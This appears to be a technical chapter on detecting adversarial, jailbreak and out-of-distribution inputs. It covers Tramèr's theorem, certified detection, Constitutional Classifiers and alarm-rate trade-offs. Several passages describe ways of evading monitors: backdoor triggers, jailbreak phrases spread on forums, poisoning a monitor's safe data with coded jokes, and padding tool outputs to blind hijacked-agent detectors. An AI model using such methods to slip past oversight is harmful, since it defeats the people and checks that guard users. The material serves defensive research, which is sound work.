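Controlling access to the system doesn't separate adversarial inputs from accidental ones either. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) point out in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* that an attacker needs no special privileges to submit an altered image and does so just as a legitimate user would.

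### Borderline cases

Some unaltered photographs reliably fool classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them into the dataset ImageNet-A. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, removed every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks recognised even weakly (leaving 8,925), limited how often the same confusion could appear (leaving 1,452), and picked 80 by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal photographs of the same classes, and people scored about 90% on ImageNet-A.

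The photographers weren't trying to fool a classifier, so any picture that did so was an accidental input. The collection is adversarial because the researchers kept the pictures that caused failures. A classifier's error rate on the collection therefore doesn't measure how often it will fail on dragonfly pictures in general.

The researchers selected the ImageNet-A images once, against fixed networks, so the test set stayed the same while later developers improved their models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a model trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Anyone repeating the selection against that model could start with the 7.4% of images it still gets wrong.

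The phrase "natural adversarial example" can also obscure the difference between adversarial and accidental inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Nobody had selected the trailer to fool the car, so it was an accidental input by the definition used here.

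A backdoor attack can make an adversarial input resemble the training data, because the attacker changes that data too. Suppose someone adds a small white square to 500 of 50,000 training images and labels them all "dog". The classifier learns to label images with the square as "dog", and the attacker can later add the square to any photograph. The altered photograph is adversarial, but it isn't clearly OOD, since 1% of the training images contain the same square. An OOD detector fitted to those images may classify it as rare but in-distribution.

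In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain that a backdoor trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the errors it causes would make users suspicious. A user can still include the trigger by chance. If the trigger is a white tile and a user happens to photograph a cat next to one, so that the classifier answers "dog", the input is accidental even though an attacker planted the cause of the error.

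An accidental input can become adversarial once people learn that it fools the model. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The first person to photograph the granola bar may just have been curious, but anyone who copies the picture to get the same result is choosing it because it fools the app.

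Copying also makes the failure more frequent. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, and one of them happens to contain a phrase that gets past its monitor. If 2,000 people copy the phrase from a forum the next day, the failure is 2,000 times as common, although neither the phrase nor the monitor has changed.

### How taxonomies draw the line

The NIST report covers only attacks and explicitly excludes failures that design flaws can cause without an attacker. It defines OOD data by when and under what conditions the data was collected. It also states that adversarial examples may or may not be OOD, which agrees with the table of four cases.

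NIST's definition of an adversarial example is narrower than Goodfellow's. The glossary in NIST's report requires a modified input that makes the model fail, which excludes the unaltered photograph of the apple and any attack that doesn't succeed. Goodfellow requires only that someone intended the input to cause a mistake, because if only successful attacks counted, every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples and nobody could measure whether a defence helped.

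Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard list eleven intentional failures and six unintended ones. The intentional failures include altered inputs, poisoned training data and backdoors. The unintended ones include distribution shift, common image corruptions and natural adversarial examples. Microsoft used the taxonomy to change how it develops software, so that its engineers consider possible attacks before they deploy a model. Sorting failures by whether there is an attacker makes sense for that purpose.

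Other classifications start from the data. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) counts adversarial inputs as a type of OOD input, alongside sensor errors and unfamiliar accents. Karunanayake and colleagues treat small adversarial changes as a covariate shift with malicious intent. Both descriptions fit an image with carefully chosen noise, but neither fits a fluent malicious request well, because the request may be entirely typical text.

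### One robustness problem or two?

Karunanayake and colleagues favour "unified robustness", a single method that protects a model against both OOD and adversarial inputs. They argue that one mechanism is easier to maintain and needs less computation than two, and that the two kinds of input may share patterns.

There is some evidence that adversarial and accidental inputs share patterns. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and flagged inputs whose features had low density. The same score helped detect ordinary mistakes, OOD images and adversarial images, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 1.00 on adversarial images, depending on the attack and the network. Scores based on logits detected ordinary mistakes well but were unreliable on adversarial images.

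However, the attacks in this experiment altered images to fool only the classifier, so the images were, in effect, accidental inputs to the detector. Karunanayake and colleagues' definition of unified robustness also covers only attacks on the classifier. They use a separate term, "robust OOD detection", for resisting inputs altered to evade the detector.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) compares accidents to random noise that corrupts a message, and attacks to an eavesdropper, Eve, who alters it on purpose. If noise scrambles the message, a 32-bit checksum (a short number computed from the message) will still match about once in four billion times. Eve can compute the correct checksum for her altered message, so it matches every time. Defending against her requires something she doesn't have, such as a secret key.

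A checksum tested only on random noise would appear almost perfect. Similarly, a detector may be useful against both accidents and attacks, but a good result on accidents can't replace a test against attackers. Testing for accidents requires a representative sample of the shifts that the system will meet. For attacks, the test needs people or programs that try to get past this particular detector, and a statement of how much they knew about it and how many attempts they had.

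## How far can adversarial inputs be detected?

In 2018 it seemed possible that one detector could catch both accidental OOD inputs and adversarial ones. An altered image can look normal to a person, but if the alteration changes the label a classifier gives it, the classifier's features for that image must have changed too. If training images rarely have similar features, a detector that scores unfamiliarity would flag the altered image along with OOD ones.

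Lee and colleagues tested this with their many-layer version of the Mahalanobis distance. They altered CIFAR-10 photographs with four known attacks, the simplest being the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They fitted the weight given to each layer either to the attack used in the test or only to FGSM. The table gives the AUROC for separating altered from unaltered photographs.

| Attack in the test | Weights fitted to that attack | Weights fitted only to FGSM |
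| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| CW | 0.958 | 0.939 |

They also fitted the detector to FGSM images instead of OOD images. At a false positive rate of 5%, it then caught 98% of photographs of scenes, almost as many as when fitted to real OOD examples. But it caught only 76% of house numbers, down from 96%, and for a CIFAR-100 classifier only 42%, down from 92%. So FGSM images had something in common with OOD images, but not enough to replace them reliably.

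Shao and colleagues later got similar results from a density model of the features. In both papers the attacks aimed to fool only the classifier. Attacks that also aim to fool the detector have since defeated most of the detectors researchers have tested against them.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that handles alterations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that handles alterations up to half that size. Researchers had largely assumed that detecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly, since a detector doesn't have to find the right label.

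The theorem needs a distance d(x, x̂) between an input x and its altered version x̂. For images, researchers often use the largest change to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a distance of 8/255 means every value may change by up to 8 steps.

The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the share of inputs for which an attacker can find a misclassified version within that distance:

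R_adv(f, ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x̂) ≠ y} ]

Here y is the correct label of x, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A detector g can also reject an input, written ⊥. Its robust risk is

R_det(g, ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{g(x) ≠ y or g(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

So g must label the unaltered input correctly and either reject or correctly label every altered version. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would have zero risk. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

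Tramèr proves that any detector g with robust risk β at distance ε can be turned into a classifier with robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run g on the input x̂. If g gives a label, output it.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose g is robust on a photograph x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x into x̂, at most ε/2 away. If g labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search will succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted input x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

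d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so g's label for x′ is also right. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever g is robust at ε. It also makes no more mistakes than g on unaltered inputs.

Suppose each input is a single number, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 6. A detector labels everything up to 1 "cat" and everything from 5 up "dog", and rejects everything in between. It is robust at a distance of 4. If an attacker moves the cat to 2, the detector rejects it, but the classifier searches within 2 of that point, from 0 to 4, where every accepted input is labeled "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 3, the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and finds inputs with both labels, so it may get the answer wrong.

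Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier f that is robust at ε/2, a detector can run f on x̂ and then search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that f labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs f's label for x̂. The detector is robust at ε because the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. Since that point is within ε/2 of x, f labels it correctly. If f labels x̂ wrongly, the search finds this disagreement and the detector rejects x̂.

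Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point exists for pixel distances if pixel values can vary continuously. It may not exist when distance is the number of words by which two prompts differ, since no prompt lies halfway between two that differ in a single word.

The detector in the converse also rejects unaltered inputs on which f isn't robust. If f classifies 94% of unaltered photographs correctly but is robust on only 75%, the detector answers correctly on only 75% of unaltered photographs.

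### What published detectors implied

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and defence B is a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2022, researchers would not have believed a claim to have built A, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255. They would have found a claim to have built B harder to judge, but by the theorem the two claims are equivalent apart from computing time.

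Classifiers have improved since then. *RobustBench* (2020) publicly ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. The best robust accuracy in 2021 was 66.56%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by taking a classifier trained on adversarial images and replacing feature values close to their average with the average, which removes part of an attacker's influence. Its model was still the most robust when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the ranking.

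RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking for 4/255. At that distance, the same model's robust accuracy must lie between 75.28% and 93.6%, which is its accuracy on unaltered photographs. If accuracy falls with distance as it did for the best classifiers of 2021, the figure would be about 86%. Defence A would then still be a record, but a much less surprising one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% at 8/255 for a classifier that relies on randomness. That result comes from a different version of the test, and Tramèr warns that defences using randomness are especially hard to evaluate.

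Detection accuracy also has a ceiling. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that people label about 90% of such altered images correctly, because roughly 10% no longer fit their original label. A detector with robust accuracy above 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that outperforms people at 8/255.

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Some papers gave only a false positive rate and a miss rate, so he added these to the ordinary error rate to get an upper bound on the robust risk. One detector had a false positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%. These add up to 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy is at least 56%. It may be higher, because the sum counts some photographs twice.

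In 12 of the 14 cases, the results implied a classifier 2 to 74 percentage points more robust than any known at the time. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 detectors that measured distance as the largest change to any pixel value.

| Alteration allowed | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half that alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
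| 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 20/255 (Lee and colleagues) | at least 81% | 59% |
| 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Every result except the one at 8/255 would still beat the ranked classifiers today. The detector in the first row implies 96% accuracy at 2/255, but none of the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel surveyed at 8/255 exceeds 95.2%, even on unaltered photographs.

The most likely explanation is that the detectors' tests were too easy. Most of these papers used fixed attacks and treated success against them as success against all attacks. One paper did use adaptive attacks, on handwritten digits, but it allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker can typically replace a digit with a genuine image of another one, which any useful detector has to accept. The paper still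 reported a miss rate of at most 5%, so its attacks can't have been close to the strongest possible within that limit.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The classifier that the theorem constructs is far too slow to use. An exhaustive search for an accepted image within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph would have to consider nine possibilities for each of 3,072 values, or about 10²⁹³¹ images. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast and robust detector, even if no fast classifier is equally robust.

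Tramèr doubts that such detectors are within reach, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing does. Classifiers trained on adversarial images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images. However, the 2024 study of robustness limits estimates that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. But that computation would go into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier spends its extra computation on each answer, and nobody has shown that extra computation per answer makes classifiers more robust.

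The proof also requires the triangle inequality, which some measures of an attack's size violate. Suppose an attacker may change one small square patch of an image, and we measure the change by the size of the patch. Changing the top left corner and then the bottom right corner takes two small patches, one after the other. But a single patch that covers both corners must cover the whole image, which is far larger than the two small patches added together.

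Jailbreaks fit the theorem even less well. Someone who wants a harmful answer can write any text that conveys the request, so the attack isn't limited to a fixed distance from an original prompt. The theorem also covers only altered versions of ID inputs, not OOD images that someone has altered to look familiar, so it doesn't establish how hard those are to detect.

### Certified detection

A certified defence proves that no alteration within a given distance can succeed, so its result doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Suppose a simple classifier answers "dog" when the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive and "cat" when it is negative. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. An input with a score of 1.0 will therefore still be classified as "dog" after any such change. If the score is 0.3, an attacker could reverse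 the answer, so the input can't be certified.

A certified classifier becomes a detector if it rejects every input it cannot certify. This is a practical version of the converse construction, with a proof replacing the impossible search. Fast proof methods for deep networks are conservative and sometimes fail even when no successful alteration exists, so the detector rejects some inputs that it could safely have accepted.

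The cost in accuracy is large. Tramèr compares the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at the time.

| Defence | Alteration allowed | Certified robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 4/255 | 39% |
| Detector | 8/255 | 37% |
| Classifier | 8/255 | 33% |
| Detector | 16/255 | 32% |

A detector's accuracy at a given distance is almost the same as a classifier's at half that distance, as the theorem would suggest. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because with unlimited computing, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every possible alteration. At a distance of 8/255, the certified classifier's accuracy was 33%, about half the 66.56% that the best uncertified classifier achieved against RobustBench's attacks in 2021. Even uncertified robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. Bunzel puts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 99.5% on these, about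 6 points above the most robust one.

A certificate of this kind shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a cat-and-dog classifier labels an aeroplane "dog" by a wide margin, certification succeeds and the detector accepts the aeroplane.

### Jailbreak detection as OOD detection

A perplexity filter flags prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch a jailbreak containing jumbled characters. Suppose ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 5 and jumbled ones 1,000. The perplexity of a whole prompt is usually the geometric mean over its tokens, so a prompt that is half jumble has a perplexity of √(5 × 1,000), or about 71, far above that of ordinary text. Fluent requests for malware and for homework help would both have a perplexity of about 5, so no threshold can separate them. The filter may also flag harmless but unusual text, as the perplexity detector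 in the MOOD benchmark did with some Swahili conversations.

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also treats jailbreak detection as OOD detection, but measures something closer to harm. Its detector protects models that read both text and images, where an attacker may put a harmful request into a picture. GPT-4o turns a content policy into a list of about 40 concepts for each category of harm, such as "data breaches" for privacy. CLIP then measures how similar the text and the image are to each concept. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, learns to reproduce the patterns of similarity found in safe inputs. The detector flags an input if the autoencoder reconstructs its pattern badly.

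The detector's AUROC across three collections of jailbreaks was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the best alternative. It was also about 60 times as fast as the next fastest detector, and it doesn't need access to the protected model's activations. Part of the result comes from updating the list of concepts as inputs arrive. Without updates, the AUROC on the three collections was between 0.84 and 0.90. With updates, the paper gives two conflicting values for the same collection, 0.947 and 0.873.

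The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks, but the list of concepts gives it a good deal of information about what to catch. The test may also have been easy. All the harmless inputs came from one dataset and the jailbreaks from others, so the detector could have succeeded partly by recognising the datasets' different styles, as some probes for harmful prompts did. The jailbreaks also came from fixed collections, and nobody had designed them to evade this detector.

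### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

Developers can instead train a monitor on examples of attacks, but attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that new jailbreaks often differ substantially from existing ones, and that detectors trained on old jailbreaks do worse on new ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, therefore generate a much wider range of attacks than anyone has collected.

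Training constitutional classifiers starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions and answers of each kind. Other steps translate and paraphrase them, and add both known jailbreaks and new ones written by a model. Two language models are then fine-tuned on this data. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

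The aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, rather than every failure. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without expertise would need reliable answers about many steps to build a weapon. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. But the chances may well not be independent, because an attack that works on one question may work on the next.

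Researchers tested a prototype defense by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

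A later version was practical to deploy, though Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated evaluations. It blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, while Claude without the classifiers blocked 14%. They appear to have chosen the thresholds using a larger collection that included these attempts, so the 95% may be slightly too high. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. False refusals were more common for questions about chemistry.

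In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced these drawbacks. They replaced the separate checks with one classifier that judges the answer in light of the question, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. They then put a monitor that uses less compute in front of this classifier, forming a cascade like the one for Gemini. In the final system, this monitor is a linear probe on Claude's activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

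The probe has to score a conversation while Claude is still writing, but its training labels describe whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so it can score the shared beginning as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token doesn't cause a refusal.

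The probe passes about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of their scores. Their errors on jailbreaks overlapped less than those of two separate language models, so the combination catches more jailbreaks than either alone.

The table compares four designs. A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

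| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

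The newest design clearly saves compute. If the older design adds about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the newest adds less than 1%. The fall in refusals is less impressive than the paper suggests, because it compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, when the paper's own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

There were too few failures to rank the designs. One failure in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older design's rate of 0.019. The questions and payments also changed between some tests.

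Attackers who get past a classifier may still get worse answers. Two techniques of the kind that got past the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but specialists outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Paid testers also found none for the newest system in about 1,700 hours of testing, but outside specialists might still find one.

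## What should a system do with an input it has flagged?

Suppose one input in 10,000 is OOD, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. A million inputs contain 100 OOD ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or 49,995. Only about one in 527 flagged inputs is OOD, so the system will nearly always be handling a normal input when it responds to a flag.

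The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision. If a share π of inputs is OOD,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

A stricter threshold raises precision but lowers recall. The table shows the trade-off for this detector, assuming that ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

| FPR | OOD inputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
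| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 89 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. With a recall of 70%, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 58% of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate. He also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. He mentioned that burglar alarms are easier to get past in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms.

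Benchmarks understate the share of alarms that would be false in deployment, because they contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of an agent's sessions were hijacked. If 0.1% were hijacked, only one alarm in 250 would be correct.

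Precision depended as much on the kind of safe sessions as on the share of attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when the safe sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to be difficult. A reported precision is therefore of little use to an operator unless the developer also describes the safe inputs.

### Choosing a response

An operator should respond to an alarm if the harm the response would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is correct, exceeds the harm a needless response would cause, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is false. If one alarm in 527 is correct, the response has to prevent more than 526 times as much harm as a needless response causes. Briefly delaying an answer could easily meet that condition, but banning the user almost never would.

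The simplest response is to abstain, which means giving no answer. This suits a classifier that assists a doctor, because the doctor can still examine the scan. It suits a public chatbot less well, since the detector above would turn away one normal user in twenty.

A system that has to keep working can fall back on a simpler action. A cleaning robot in an unfamiliar room could put away its harsh cleaning materials and only sweep. The fallback has to be safe for inputs that nobody anticipated, and stopping isn't always safe. A car that brakes hard on a motorway whenever its detector flags an input will cause accidents.

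The system can also pass the input to a monitor that uses more compute, as in the Gemini cascade. Suppose this second monitor flags 95% of the OOD inputs it receives and 0.1% of the normal ones. It examines only the 50,090 flagged inputs and leaves 90 true alarms and 50 false ones. But the normal inputs it receives are the ones the first detector wrongly flagged. If the same oddities cause the second monitor to wrongly flag 5% of them, about 2,500 false alarms remain and only one alarm in 29 is correct.

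People are usually the most expensive monitor. At three minutes each, the original 50,090 alarms would take about 2,500 hours to review, and the 140 left by the better second monitor would take seven hours. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier research in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. With that limit, people in the example would review about 20,000 of every million inputs, and 89 of those reviewed would be OOD. Reviewers who find nothing in hundreds of cases are likely to become careless. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists this "alarm fatigue" among the harms of false positives, along with wasted money and lost trust.

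### When abstaining is worth its cost

Chow's rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs C, abstaining costs A, and a right answer costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs (1 − p)C on average. The system should therefore abstain when

(1 − p)C > A, or equivalently p < 1 − A/C

If a wrong diagnosis costs €1,000 and a specialist's review costs €50, the system should abstain whenever p, the probability that its diagnosis is correct, is below 95%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of this rule in which the cost of abstaining can vary from case to case. If a review costs €200 at night, the system should abstain then only when p is below 80%.

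The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a ratio A/C of 0.2 and two classes, the rule gives the same answer for a probability of 0.88 as for 0.96. But classifiers' confidence is often too high. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A cat-and-dog classifier that is overconfident only about dogs could then have a higher threshold for "dog" than for "cat".

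Separate thresholds don't solve the problem of inputs that belong to no known class. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a system that receives both difficult ID inputs and OOD ones. If every wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs c, and any answer to an OOD input is wrong, their rule is to abstain when

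(1 − p) + (1 − c) × π/(1 − π) × r(x) > c

Here r(x) is the ratio of the input's OOD density to its ID density. The first term measures uncertainty about which class the input belongs to, and the second measures uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. Without OOD inputs, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

The table applies the rule to three photographs with c = 0.1. The system abstains if the total exceeds 0.1.

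| Photograph | p | r(x) | Total if 1 input in 100 is OOD | Total if 1 in 10,000 is OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spaniel | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Blurred animal | 0.60 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Aeroplane | 0.98 | 50 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

When OOD inputs are very rare, the best decision is to answer "dog" for the aeroplane, even though the photograph is 50 times as probable under the OOD distribution. That ratio would have to exceed about 900 to justify abstaining. Answering "dog" seems wrong only because the example gives all mistakes the same weight. If a mistake on an OOD input could kill someone, the operator should give it a much higher weight, which Narasimhan and colleagues' general rule allows.

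Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that confidence alone can be useless for deciding when to abstain. Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but might also be a fox. The classifier gives cat and dog 50% each whether the chance of a fox is 1% or 90%, so no confidence threshold can separate the two cases. The density ratio would separate them, but estimating it requires OOD examples or an assumption about them. They offer one method that combines any confidence score with any OOD score, and another that learns from an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD inputs, which a deployed system might collect.

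### Adding flagged inputs to the training data

If reviewers find that a flagged input was harmless, developers can add it to the data that defines what is normal. This works well when inputs are unfamiliar by accident. A new camera, for example, keeps producing the same kind of photograph whatever the developers do, so a few verified examples can prevent thousands of false alarms. Adding 20 Swahili conversations did this for one detector.

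An attacker can exploit the same process without sending reviewers any harmful messages. In an earlier example, a combined monitor caught a jailbreak with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 80 from the training data. With a weight of 0.1 on the distance, it scored 9, above the threshold of 8. Suppose the jailbreak is written in a letter code, and the attacker first sends 20 harmless jokes in the same code. Reviewers decode the jokes, correctly judge them harmless and add them to the 40,000 safe conversations.

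A typical safe conversation has a distance of 60, so the code accounts for a squared distance of 80² − 60² = 2,800. The 20 jokes multiply the variance in that direction by

1 + 20 × 2,800 / 40,000 = 2.4

The jailbreak's distance then falls to √(60² + 2,800/2.4), or about 69, and its combined score falls to 7.9, so the monitor no longer flags it. Every label in the data is correct, so checking the labels more carefully would not have prevented this.

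Developers can prevent an attacker from choosing the new examples by writing or translating them themselves. They can also test the monitor on harmful inputs in the same style before accepting an addition. If the guard model can't read the letter code, making the code look familiar to the monitor removes the only protection against it.

Leaving flagged inputs out of the data carries a different risk. If a monitor keeps blocking people who write in Swahili, they may stop using the service. The next batch of training data then contains even less Swahili, and the monitor becomes more likely to flag it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops like this one, in which a model's outputs change its later inputs, as a cause of distribution shift.

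### Combining detectors for accidents and attacks

Since an unfamiliar input may be a fault or an attack, an operator can run an OOD detector alongside a guard model and respond differently to their alarms. If only the OOD detector raises an alarm, the system might use a fallback that is safe in both cases, such as answering without access to tools. An alarm from the guard model could justify a refusal.

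If an alarm from either of two monitors triggers the same response, the system catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Two monitors with false positive rates of 1% each can flag up to 2% of normal inputs. If each monitor misses 30% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 9% of attacks get past both. If the second monitor instead misses 80% of the attacks that the first misses, 24% get past both.

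*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an ensemble that did worse than a single detector, AIDE-PROGAN, at detecting AI-generated images. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of AIDE-PROGAN's alarms would be right, but only 13% of the ensemble's would be. These figures imply that the ensemble caught only about 6% more generated images than AIDE-PROGAN.

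Combining a probe with a monitor that reads text has had mixed results. In two of Gao's tests, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, adding a probe raised recall from 38% to 64% on high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% on requests that a model would refuse. In the test with planted instructions, the combined monitor caught the same 22 of 38 cases as the text monitor alone, with thresholds set for a 10% rate. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so a probe can help only where the text monitor misses something that a perfect reader of the same text would catch.

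Detectors can also share a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Three of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied partly on the tool outputs that an agent had read, including their length. The researchers added 1,200 characters to each output containing planted instructions. Recall fell from 77% to 3% for one detector, 68% to 0% for another, and 80% to 53% for the third. They didn't test whether the longer instructions would still fool the agent, but adding a second detector with the same weakness would have helped little.

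### Counting alarms by conversation or task

An operator who reviews whole conversations has to count false alarms per conversation. If a monitor checks a safe conversation 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 64%. Real checks are rarely independent. Gao shows that for ten checks with the same 5% rate, the chance can range from 5%, if the same conversations trigger every alarm, to 50%, if no two alarms fall in the same conversation.

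The operator can avoid guessing by taking the highest score in each safe validation conversation and setting the threshold from those maxima. This requires enough independent conversations or tasks. One of Gao's tests, of a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent safe task templates, and even a 10% limit on false alarms required 29, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao reports this as a failure to find a usable policy, because having no false alarms is not useful if the monitor never raises an alarm at all.

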